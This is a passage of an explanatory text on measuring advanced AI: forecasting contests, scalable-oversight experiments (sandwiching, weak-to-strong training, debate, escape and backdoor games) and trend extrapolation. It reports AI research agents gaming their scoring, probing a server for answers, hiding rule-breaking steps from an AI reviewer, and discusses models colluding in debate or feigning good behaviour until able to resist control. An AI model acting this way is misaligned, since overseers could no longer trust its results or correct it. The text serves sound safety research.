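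100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of 0 is a tie, and −20 means the bots gave the event a probability about 18 per cent lower than the Pros did (for example, 57 per cent where the Pros gave 70).

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
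| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The Pros were still slightly ahead of the bots in 2026, but the difference could have been due to chance. Individual results favored the Pros more clearly, with nine of the ten beating every bot. The bots seemed to be falling behind until the middle of 2025, then closed almost the whole gap within a year, though each tournament used different questions.

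Superforecasters are a separate group from the Pros, and there is less evidence about them. The only public ranking that compares them with AI is ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters led in October 2025 with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The best of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. Many more systems ranked above the superforecasters in early results on questions about data series such as share prices, where looking up past figures helps a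 lot.

The superforecasters on ForecastBench last made predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the questions that AI systems answer now. Warren Hatch objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that newer AI systems and superforecasters have answered no questions in common. Hatch works for Good Judgment, which owns the trademark on "Superforecaster", so he has a commercial reason to be sceptical. But his objection is correct, and the institute itself warns that its estimate becomes less reliable each year. Hatch proposes a contest with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring for both sides, and says that no leading AI company has accepted. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

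These results do not yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction. The best bots have only matched the Pros, who are trained and could discuss each question with one another. All these contests also mix geopolitics with other subjects, and geopolitics may be where people keep up with AI longest. But the Pros had a clear lead a year earlier, and a few more months of similar progress would cast serious doubt on the prediction.

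Narayanan and Kapoor could still point to people who use AI. Forecasters already work with it, and Yann Riviere of the start-up Mantic told Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's AI like another professional on his team. A future tournament could test the same AI alone and paired with a trained forecaster who is free to overrule it. If the pair did no better than the AI alone, the person would not be improving the forecasts.

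AI's advantage in forecasting looks much like its advantage in persuasion. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen says he thinks its agent can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, it read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. He had expected AI's poorer judgement to hold it back, but he now thinks people often rely on judgement because they lack time for a full analysis. If so, AI could surpass the best forecasters just by being more thorough, and its results would reveal little about whether it also reasons better.

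### How much room there is above the best forecasters

A system cannot predict what is not predictable, however intelligent it is. If the real chance of an event is c and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is

c(1 − c) + (p − c)²

Forecasters can reduce the second term to zero by giving the right probability, but the first term depends only on the event. It is zero for a finished football match, 0.25 for the toss of a fair coin, and 0.21 for an event with a 70 per cent chance, which is the score of the honest forecaster above. Nobody knows c for an election or a war, so nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' 0.081 a better forecaster could eliminate. If AI scores stopped improving, researchers would not know whether the systems had reached the limit of their own ability or the best score possible for those events.

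Some writers expect strict limits to intelligence because many systems are hard to predict. Sotala takes this argument seriously because he defines intelligence as the ability to predict which actions will best achieve one's goals. In many systems, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubled every day, making the starting measurements ten times more accurate would extend a useful forecast by only a little over three days. This is why weather forecasts become worthless after about 15 days. A superintelligent system would face the same growth in errors, and Sotala thinks forecasts of human societies may have a similar problem.

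He replies that even if a limit exists, people may not be near it. Research on expertise helps explain why they might not be. People become real experts when the same signs reliably lead to the same results and they soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters and chess masters work under both conditions. Stockbrokers and intelligence analysts tend to perform poorly, and many analysts never learn whether a particular judgement was correct.

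AI may be able to overcome the lack of feedback in forecasting. Start-ups give their systems only the information available before a past event, have them forecast it, change the instructions and repeat the process as often as they like. People cannot practise this way because they cannot forget an outcome they already know. The method only works if the underlying model has not already read about the outcome.

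More feedback would not improve forecasts where the available signs have little predictive value. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein put long-term political forecasts in this category. They point out that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and that no one could have predicted how. Over shorter periods, forecasters differ a lot in skill. Results published in 2015 showed that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, so ordinary forecasters were then well short of the limit of what was possible.

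In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much forecasting could still improve. He was answering Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets did only 3 to 6 per cent better than simple statistical models at forecasting sports results and cinema takings. Reeves thinks the remaining error may be pure chance. Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues keep matches even, for example with salary caps. The best forecasts in the sports data beat a 50 per cent guess by 0.04 on the Brier scale, compared with 0.13 for the Metaculus Pros.

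Alexander then imagined a prediction market that puts an event at 50 per cent, and asked what probability the best possible AI would give on average if the event was going to happen. He got 54, 56 or 62 per cent, depending on which past advance he used as a guide. For the highest figure, he assumed that top forecasters are as far from perfection as top chess players are. He calls much of this "napkin math", and it is too rough to show more than that the gain over the market could be modest. He still thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

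A modest lead could still matter a great deal. Kahneman and Klein describe poker and warfare as highly uncertain, yet skilled players and commanders reliably improve their chances. A system that was only slightly better than people at each decision could win most long contests against them, so limits on how well it can predict events do not limit its power to the same degree.

Forecasting contests also leave out much of what people would want from a superintelligent adviser. A government that asks how a new law would affect crime needs one forecast for passing the law and another for not passing it, but only one of them can be scored, because the government will either pass the law or not. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on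 ordinary ones. Researchers could ask AI to forecast the results of randomised trials, which compare a policy with its absence, but most decisions about war or national law can't be tested that way.

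## Weaker supervisors judging stronger systems

When nobody can check a system's advice against a known answer, someone has to judge it, and anyone judging a superintelligent system would be much less capable than the system. Researchers study this situation by pairing a strong model with a weaker judge, either a person or another model, on questions whose answers the researchers know but the judge does not. The judge either consults the strong model or helps train it.

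### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021) described a version of this design, which she called "sandwiching", in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Her example was health advice from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. GPT-3 had learned a great deal about illnesses and remedies and could probably have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but its answers tended to resemble what a random internet user would write. In a sandwiching experiment, the model's ability lies between that of two groups, such as people without medical training and doctors. The untrained group has to get good advice out of the model without help from the doctors, who only grade the result.

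Cotra left out systems like AlphaGo Zero on purpose. They may play moves that top players would not even recognise as good, but the result of each game is enough to train them. She was interested in tasks that have no such training signal.

Cotra saw no particular reason for a technique that worked in several fields, and for judges with different amounts of knowledge, to fail just as models went from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. Her argument is reasonable for that small step, but superintelligence would be a large one. She conceded that her projects were not designed to catch a model that behaves well only until it is strong enough to resist control. She expected milder cases of this behavior to appear first, while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, which would let researchers study them.

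One commenter on her post compared the untrained group to a business owner who doesn't know the law and hires a lawyer who doesn't know the business to write a contract. People have had this problem for centuries, and owners who also know the law still usually get better contracts. The comparison is discouraging, but someone using a chatbot can clear the conversation and ask the same question afresh, which an owner can't do with a lawyer.

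In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues describe a simplified sandwiching experiment at Anthropic that used existing answer keys in place of experts. Ten people took part, five on each of two tests. One test used exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that runs from high-school to professional level. The other used questions from QuALITY, a benchmark about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and allowed five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot and another 100 without it.

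| Who answered | Correct on MMLU | Correct on QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the chatbot | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone by questioning it cleverly. Some asked for facts and definitions before mentioning the exam question, so that a wrong answer would not sway them. Others asked about each of the four choices separately, restarting the conversation in between, which exposed contradictions much as the consistency checks on chess programs did. For the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text for them.

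The participants were less good at judging whether they were right. When their combined vote showed the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, it was correct only 81 per cent of the time on MMLU and 88 per cent on QuALITY. They sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them. Overconfidence is worse for a supervisor than a low score, because a supervisor who doubts an answer can refer it to someone else.

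Bowman and colleagues also made the task easier than real supervision by revealing the correct answer after each question. A supervisor of a superintelligent system would never find out which methods of questioning had worked. The researchers excluded the best participant on each of the two tests because both did better alone than the chatbot did. This was necessary to create a gap in ability between the participants and the chatbot, but it also removed the people the chatbot was least likely to help.

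### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Experiments with people are slow. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a team at OpenAI that included Ilya Sutskever replaced the human judge with a small language model. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers to some questions, and have it answer others. Many of its answers will be wrong.
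2. Train a large model, the student, on the small model's answers.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the "strong ceiling", the best that the large model could be expected to do.

A student that simply copied its supervisor would make the same mistakes. But the student has already learned a lot from its original training text and may need the supervisor's answers only to see what the task is. Burns and colleagues measure how far it gets with the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

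PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, the student 72 per cent and the strong ceiling 80 per cent. Then PGR = (72 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.6, so weak supervision has recovered 60 per cent of the possible improvement. A student no better than its supervisor gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling gets 1. Because PGR is relative, it doesn't show how accurate the student is or how much its accuracy has improved. The student here still gets 28 per cent of questions wrong. If the ceiling were only 62 per cent, a student scoring 61.5 per cent would have a PGR of 0.75 despite beating its supervisor by only 1.5 percentage points.

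Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had received about ten million times as much training computation as the smallest. Students almost always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR with simple training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers: nearly 80% for the widest gap |
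| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Using models of intermediate size as steps |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the replies without the ratings: 10 to 20 points more |

On the language benchmarks, large students tended to pick up their supervisor's mistakes as training went on. To counter this, the team also rewarded students during training for making confident predictions, even when these contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical PGR rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. The method relies on the student's predictions being more accurate than the supervisor's, and it helped little or did harm when the two were close in ability.

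In chess, a larger student recovered less of the gap from the same supervisor. Results improved when the smallest model trained a slightly larger one, which trained the next, and so on. Having each generation of AI help supervise the next is an old proposal for supervising superintelligence. The method brought only small improvements on the language benchmarks and none on chatbot replies.

Results were worst on the most relevant task, predicting which chatbot replies people will prefer. Companies train chatbots with a model that makes these predictions, so if it predicts poorly, everything the chatbot learns from it is poorly supervised. Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual way of training on human feedback would probably work badly for superhuman models.

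### Debate and the size of the gap

Irving and colleagues proposed another method in 2018, in which two strong models defend different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument can recognise it once an opponent has pointed it out. The participants in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues barely noticed false claims, but they had no opposing model to point them out.

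In 2024, teams led by Akbir Khan and Zachary Kenton tested debate with language models. In these experiments the debaters usually know more than the judge because they can read an article that the judge cannot see. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) summarises both studies as finding that a judge can become more accurate by interacting with a stronger model, and that more capable judges may do better. But each study tried only a few models, so neither could show how the judge's success depends on the gap in capability between judge and debaters.

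Engels and colleagues tried to measure this by having language models play four games in which a "Guard" supervises a "Houdini" that tries to escape supervision. They calculated each model's Elo rating in each role from the results, then compared those ratings with a rough measure of general ability, the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. A model rated 400 points above another on Chatbot Arena wins about ten votes in eleven against it.

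| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated chance that supervision succeeds across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one killer among six players before it eliminates the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

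Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Across a gap of this size, debate gave the judge almost no advantage over guessing. Engels and colleagues calculated these figures from straight lines fitted to the ratings, rather than by counting games won. They assumed that every model lay on those lines and that the supervisors used the best possible number of intermediate steps.

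Intermediate steps help only up to a point. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles, and that a Guard has an even chance against a Houdini 400 points more capable. If a model halfway between them serves as a second Guard, each Guard faces a gap of 200 points and wins 76 per cent of the time. Both steps have to succeed, so the overall chance is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58 per cent. With two intermediate models, each of the three steps has an 82 per cent chance of success, but the chance that all three succeed is only 56 per cent. If the game favours a Houdini over an equally capable Guard, a single step is usually best.

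The risk of failure also accumulates over time if each new generation of AI needs fresh supervision. Even with a 95 per cent chance of success per generation, the chance of fourteen successes in a row is below one half.

The trends may be more useful than the percentages. In debate, more capable judges won more often, while more capable debaters did not, so a better judge would help even against very persuasive opponents. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won more often because more of their faults worked as intended, not because they hid them any better. That advantage should end once nearly all of the faults work.

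On some tasks, ability helps only up to a point. Engels and colleagues tested a simple game in which players take turns counting towards 21. Once a model had found the best strategy, further ability gave it no advantage. A supervisor who could confine a superintelligent system to such tasks would be at no disadvantage for being less intelligent, but most of the work people want from it is far more open-ended.

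All four games are also much simpler than real supervision. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were instructed to, the hidden faults were often obvious to people, and in Wargames another language model decided whether the escape had succeeded. In debate, two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other. A dishonest debater could also make an argument so tangled that its opponent cannot point to the error. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues of when debate remains reliable despite such arguments.

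### What newer experiments changed

The models in the first weak-to-strong experiments belonged to OpenAI, so outsiders could not repeat the work exactly. Scherlis and colleagues reproduced it in 2024 with models that anyone can download. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) follows their set-up with twelve pairs of supervisor and student on fifteen of the original language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the students had 7 to 9 billion, a far narrower gap than OpenAI's widest.

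The paper proposes an explanation for how a model that is right 60 per cent of the time can reach 75 per cent by learning from a supervisor that is right only 70 per cent of the time. Suppose the supervisor gets 70 out of 100 questions right. If the student's 60 correct answers include 15 that the supervisor gets wrong, at least one of them answers 85 questions correctly, which leaves room for the student to overtake its supervisor. If all 60 are among the supervisor's 70, that total is only 70. On this explanation, a student improves because it has knowledge that its supervisor lacks, and being larger helps only to the extent that it adds such knowledge. The method therefore offers little protection against mistakes that both models make.

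By 2026 AI agents were doing the experiments. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents this partly as a way for safety research to keep up with models that already help to build their successors. The company gave agents the problem that Burns and colleagues had worked on, training a strong model with only a weaker one's supervision, and says the agents outperformed human researchers. Jengar's *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached a PGR (performance gap recovered) of 97 per cent in five days for $18,000, compared with 23 per cent in seven days for human researchers.

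The 97 per cent result does not show that a weak supervisor is almost as good as correct answers, because the agents could repeatedly score their ideas against correct answers that the researchers held, and improve them. Nobody supervising a superintelligent system would have such a score. *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, a summary of the study, reports that the agents also exploited the scoring. One guessed whichever answer was most common in a set of mathematics problems, and another probed the scoring server for the correct answers. The summary also warns that the laboratory gains did not generalise.

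### Automated alignment researchers

A study from August 2026 gave AI agents a wider range of problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. They worked on ten failures:

- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief
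- giving in to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to help with something harmful
- obeying instructions that someone has hidden in a document
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting a loophole in a goal
- hiding uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read earlier results, wrote a short paper describing a new method, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and calculated, for each one, the fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the method had closed. It combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method had to work on all the benchmarks to score well. If a method closes 0.9 of the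 gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43. If it closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, its total is zero.

For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on another benchmark that the agents never saw, so the agents probably had not just found ways to raise particular scores. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all of a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

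For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the distance and people closed 20 per cent.

Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven. The people submitted a plan and never saw its score, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The AI result is also the best of roughly 150 methods, and because the scores are noisy, the highest one is partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general ability. But the geometric mean gives zero to any plan that fails on a single benchmark, and the people had no chance to fix a plan that failed this way.

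The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea, or 8.6 hours on the four failures where people had scored above zero, so their early attempts were usually no better than that idea. Their advantage seems to have come from repeated trials, which cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. A fairer test would let people run and revise their experiments too. New groups of agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which suggests that they did not need people to set their initial direction on these problems.

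In this study a strong system improved much weaker ones, so the supervision that matters is people's supervision of the agents. People could not inspect every method and mostly relied on benchmarks instead. Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks already measure, and contrast these with problems such as scalable oversight, where people could miss an automated researcher's errors. Their post about the study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title describes the evidence better, because it omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

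Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and others hid a rule-breaking step so that an automated reviewer would approve their code. The reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8. It could read code far faster than a person, but it may have had the same blind spots as the agents. Cheating that every reviewer missed cannot be counted.

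### Whether the artificial gap resembles the real one

The student models in these experiments were trained on large amounts of human writing, which may have made them unusually easy to supervise. If a model's training data included thousands of science questions with correct answers, even a poor supervisor can draw out what it has learned. Burns and colleagues call this problem "pretraining leakage" and think it may have made their results too optimistic. The multiple-choice questions that Bowman and colleagues used are also common on the web. A superintelligent system's most important knowledge, however, might come from its own experiments and appear in no human text.

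Burns and colleagues began testing this with images. They used AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to supervise newer networks that had learned from pictures without any labels. The newer networks did much better than AlexNet, so they had not needed to see correct answers in their earlier training. But people had chosen the categories, so the experiment shows only that a weak supervisor can bring out a concept people already have.

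Future models will also be very good at predicting what people think. A model that learns from human judgements could learn to give the answers its supervisor would give, including the mistakes, even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. Burns and colleagues found that larger students instead copied fewer of their supervisor's errors. However, those students had no earlier exposure to the errors of small language models, whereas any model trained on human writing has had extensive exposure to human errors. The team suggested having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models to see whether the results are similar. Children would make human mistakes, and adults could check the answers.

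Shared errors become harder to deal with as AI takes over more of the judging. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of ways to train models with less human input, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that feedback becomes more prone to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. Suppose a model and its reviewer each miss one fault in ten. If their misses are independent, only one fault in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same faults, one in ten does, the same as with no reviewer. In an experiment, researchers can use the hidden answers to tell which case applies. Nobody has those answers in actual use, so developers would need reviewers whose errors they had already measured and found to be different from the model's.

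These problems concern judges who understand the question but cannot answer it. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that people may not even be able to frame the questions that matter to a superintelligent system. He cannot give an example of an option that no human could think of, so he imagines humans who exist to serve ants, by the ants' own idea of what is good.

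If these humans do only what ants understand, they build bridges and spear anteaters but do not know what to do when a disease wipes out the colonies. If they learn to enjoy killing anteaters, they breed them on farms and release them beside the colonies to have more to kill. The ants could not have foreseen this or understood it afterwards. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where a predator is but cannot explain an infection. In another version, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and it is not clear that this question has an answer.

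In the experiments above, the judge always had a question to answer or a benchmark to score, and somebody knew what a good result looked like. An ant could not have listed "develop an antifungal drug" as an option. Conitzer concludes that the methods researchers can test today are generally less likely to work on an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. He thinks they may still be important for less capable systems, some of which could also be extremely dangerous.

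Much depends on whether the comparison with ants is right. Ants cannot learn what a disease is, but people can learn new concepts, and a superintelligent system could teach them. Conitzer takes this reply seriously but doubts that everything important is within human reach. He gives quantum physics as possible evidence, since people still have little intuitive grasp of it a century after its discovery. Yet physicists can calculate with quantum theory and check its predictions to many decimal places, so they may be able to judge some things well that they cannot picture. Checking predictions would not help with a plan whose consequences nobody could test in advance.

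A commenter on Cotra's post pointed out that people can also fail to ask the right question long before a system is that far ahead of them. Someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion reactor and never think to ask whether the design would also make it easier to build a bomb. Researchers could study this with a different kind of sandwiching experiment. They could give people without medical training a treatment plan that contains a dangerous drug interaction, say nothing about interactions, and let them question an AI for as long as they liked. Doctors would count how many people found the danger. The experiment could only test for dangers that doctors already know about.

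## Extrapolating from measured trends

The experiments so far test existing systems. Researchers estimate how soon a far stronger system might arrive by extrapolating from past progress, measured by how well models predict text, their combined score on many benchmarks, or how long a task they can complete.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. If it gives the word that actually comes next a probability p, its loss on that word is −ln p. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69, and one of 25 per cent gives 1.39, so a lower loss means better predictions. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that the average loss falls in a regular way, called a power law, as models grow:

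L = a + b × x^(−c)

Here x is the computing power used for training, and a is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit a, b and c to small training runs, then use the formula to predict the loss of a large one. If c is 0.05, ten times as much computing multiplies the avoidable part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Halving it requires 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much computing, which would take six years at the tenfold yearly growth in effective computing that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

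A fitted law applies only to a particular way of training. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that many large models were trained on too little data for their size. Another team later trained models with 1.2 to 2.4 billion parameters that rivaled models with 7 to 13 billion, partly by using more data per parameter.

Some abilities don't follow a simple power law at all. Skill at arithmetic can stay flat over a wide range of model sizes and then rise sharply, and on some tasks models get worse before they get better. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula that allows for such changes of direction. With a single break, the version in *Towards Trustable Language Models* (2024) becomes

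y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

Here y is the loss or another measure of performance, and d is the amount of computing at which the break occurs. When x is far below d, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the formula reduces to a simple power law with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is.

Caballero and colleagues report that their formula extrapolates considerably better than the other formulas on the tasks they compared. But it can't reveal a sharp break that lies beyond the data. If f = 0.1 and c₁ = 1, for example, even a model trained with half the computing power at which the break occurs would differ from the unbroken curve by only about a hundredth of one per cent, far less than the noise in most measurements.

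### Many benchmarks on one scale

Few people care about loss for its own sake, so forecasters also track benchmark scores. Any one benchmark is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into a single scale. Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is

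score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 per cent when C equals D.

On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, the original GPT-4, which Ho and colleagues put at 1.60, should score 31 per cent, and GPT-5, which they put at 2.65, should score 79 per cent. Future models at 4.4 and 5.0 would score 99.2 and 99.8 per cent, too close to tell apart. Testers would need a harder benchmark to separate them, and could link it to the old one using models tested on both.

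A program adjusts every C, D and α until the formula matches the real scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models. The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that line gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

They also checked what the method would have predicted in September 2024. Its forecast for the following year was slightly too low, probably because developers had just begun to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When they allowed the trend line one change in slope, the best fit showed growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024.

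Ho and colleagues tested how quickly the method could detect such an acceleration. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38 per cent of simulations in which nothing had changed. If progress accelerated in one period out of ten and the method caught every case, about three alarms in four would still be false. An alarm can prompt researchers to look more closely, but on its own it is weak evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

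The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by the working time a skilled person needs to complete them, which is easier for most people to picture than a capability score of 4.4.

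Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest was to pick out a certain kind of file from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. A far longer one, making a program for testing share-trading strategies run much faster, takes eight hours. They recorded more than 800 attempts by professionals and used the typical time of the successful ones. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the team fitted this curve to its successes and failures:

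p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If β is 1, the formula becomes p = h/(h + t). A model with a horizon of 60 minutes would then complete half of one-hour tasks, 20 per cent of four-hour tasks and 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks. Its horizon at 80 per cent reliability is therefore a quarter of its horizon at 50 per cent. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons.

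The time horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace at a given success rate. Readers often take it for the length of time an AI can work on its own, a misreading that one of the paper's main authors corrected in a note for METR (2026). The model usually finishes a task much faster than a person would.

A model's time horizon also depends on whose completion times are used to measure the tasks. On a set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better, so the models' horizons are closer to what a capable newcomer can do than to what an experienced employee can.

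### A forecast for one year

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes in the table that METR (2026) published in January. The same publication gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts. After n days, the predicted horizon in minutes is

60 × 2^(n / doubling time)

| Start of trend | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 | Forecast for February 2028 |
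|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 hours | 48 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 hours | 330 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 hours | 5,100 hours |

In February 2026, METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is twelve times the starting value, or one doubling every 102 days. Extrapolating the long-run trend gives less than a third of the measured value, and extrapolating the fastest trend gives 1.4 times the measured value.

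But METR calculated the fastest trend in January 2026 using most of the models released in 2025, so it did not really predict anything. A forecast made in early 2025 would have used a doubling time of about seven months and given roughly the answer in the first row.

METR also changed its method during the year. In January it enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. Its estimate of the horizon rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and fell by 57 per cent for one version of GPT-4. These revisions shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. In March it fixed a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes (METR, 2026). The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on earlier ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that Claude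 Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. The comparison above therefore uses a starting value from before the correction and a result from after it.

For a one-year forecast, the choice of trend matters more than these corrections. Over three years, it matters so much that the forecasts for 2028 range from a little over a working week to about two and a half years of full-time work.

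The pace of growth could rise or fall. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a large share of developers' computing budgets. Kwa and colleagues think the trend could speed up if AI does AI research, and slow down if computing grows more slowly.

Past data cannot show whether exponential growth will continue. METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the curve that most predictions of an intelligence explosion are based on. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an S-curve looks like an exponential until growth starts to slow, and before then small differences in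 the data lead to very different predictions of where it will level off.

Trends can also mislead within months. One team measured how long a task models could do without writing out any reasoning. From data up to April 2026, its median forecast was 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, the same team's *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gave an estimate for that model already in line with the 30 minutes that the UK AI Security Institute had obtained for mathematics alone.

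### Where the measurements ran out

METR's tasks stopped being hard enough at about the time Claude Opus 4.6 appeared. The enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

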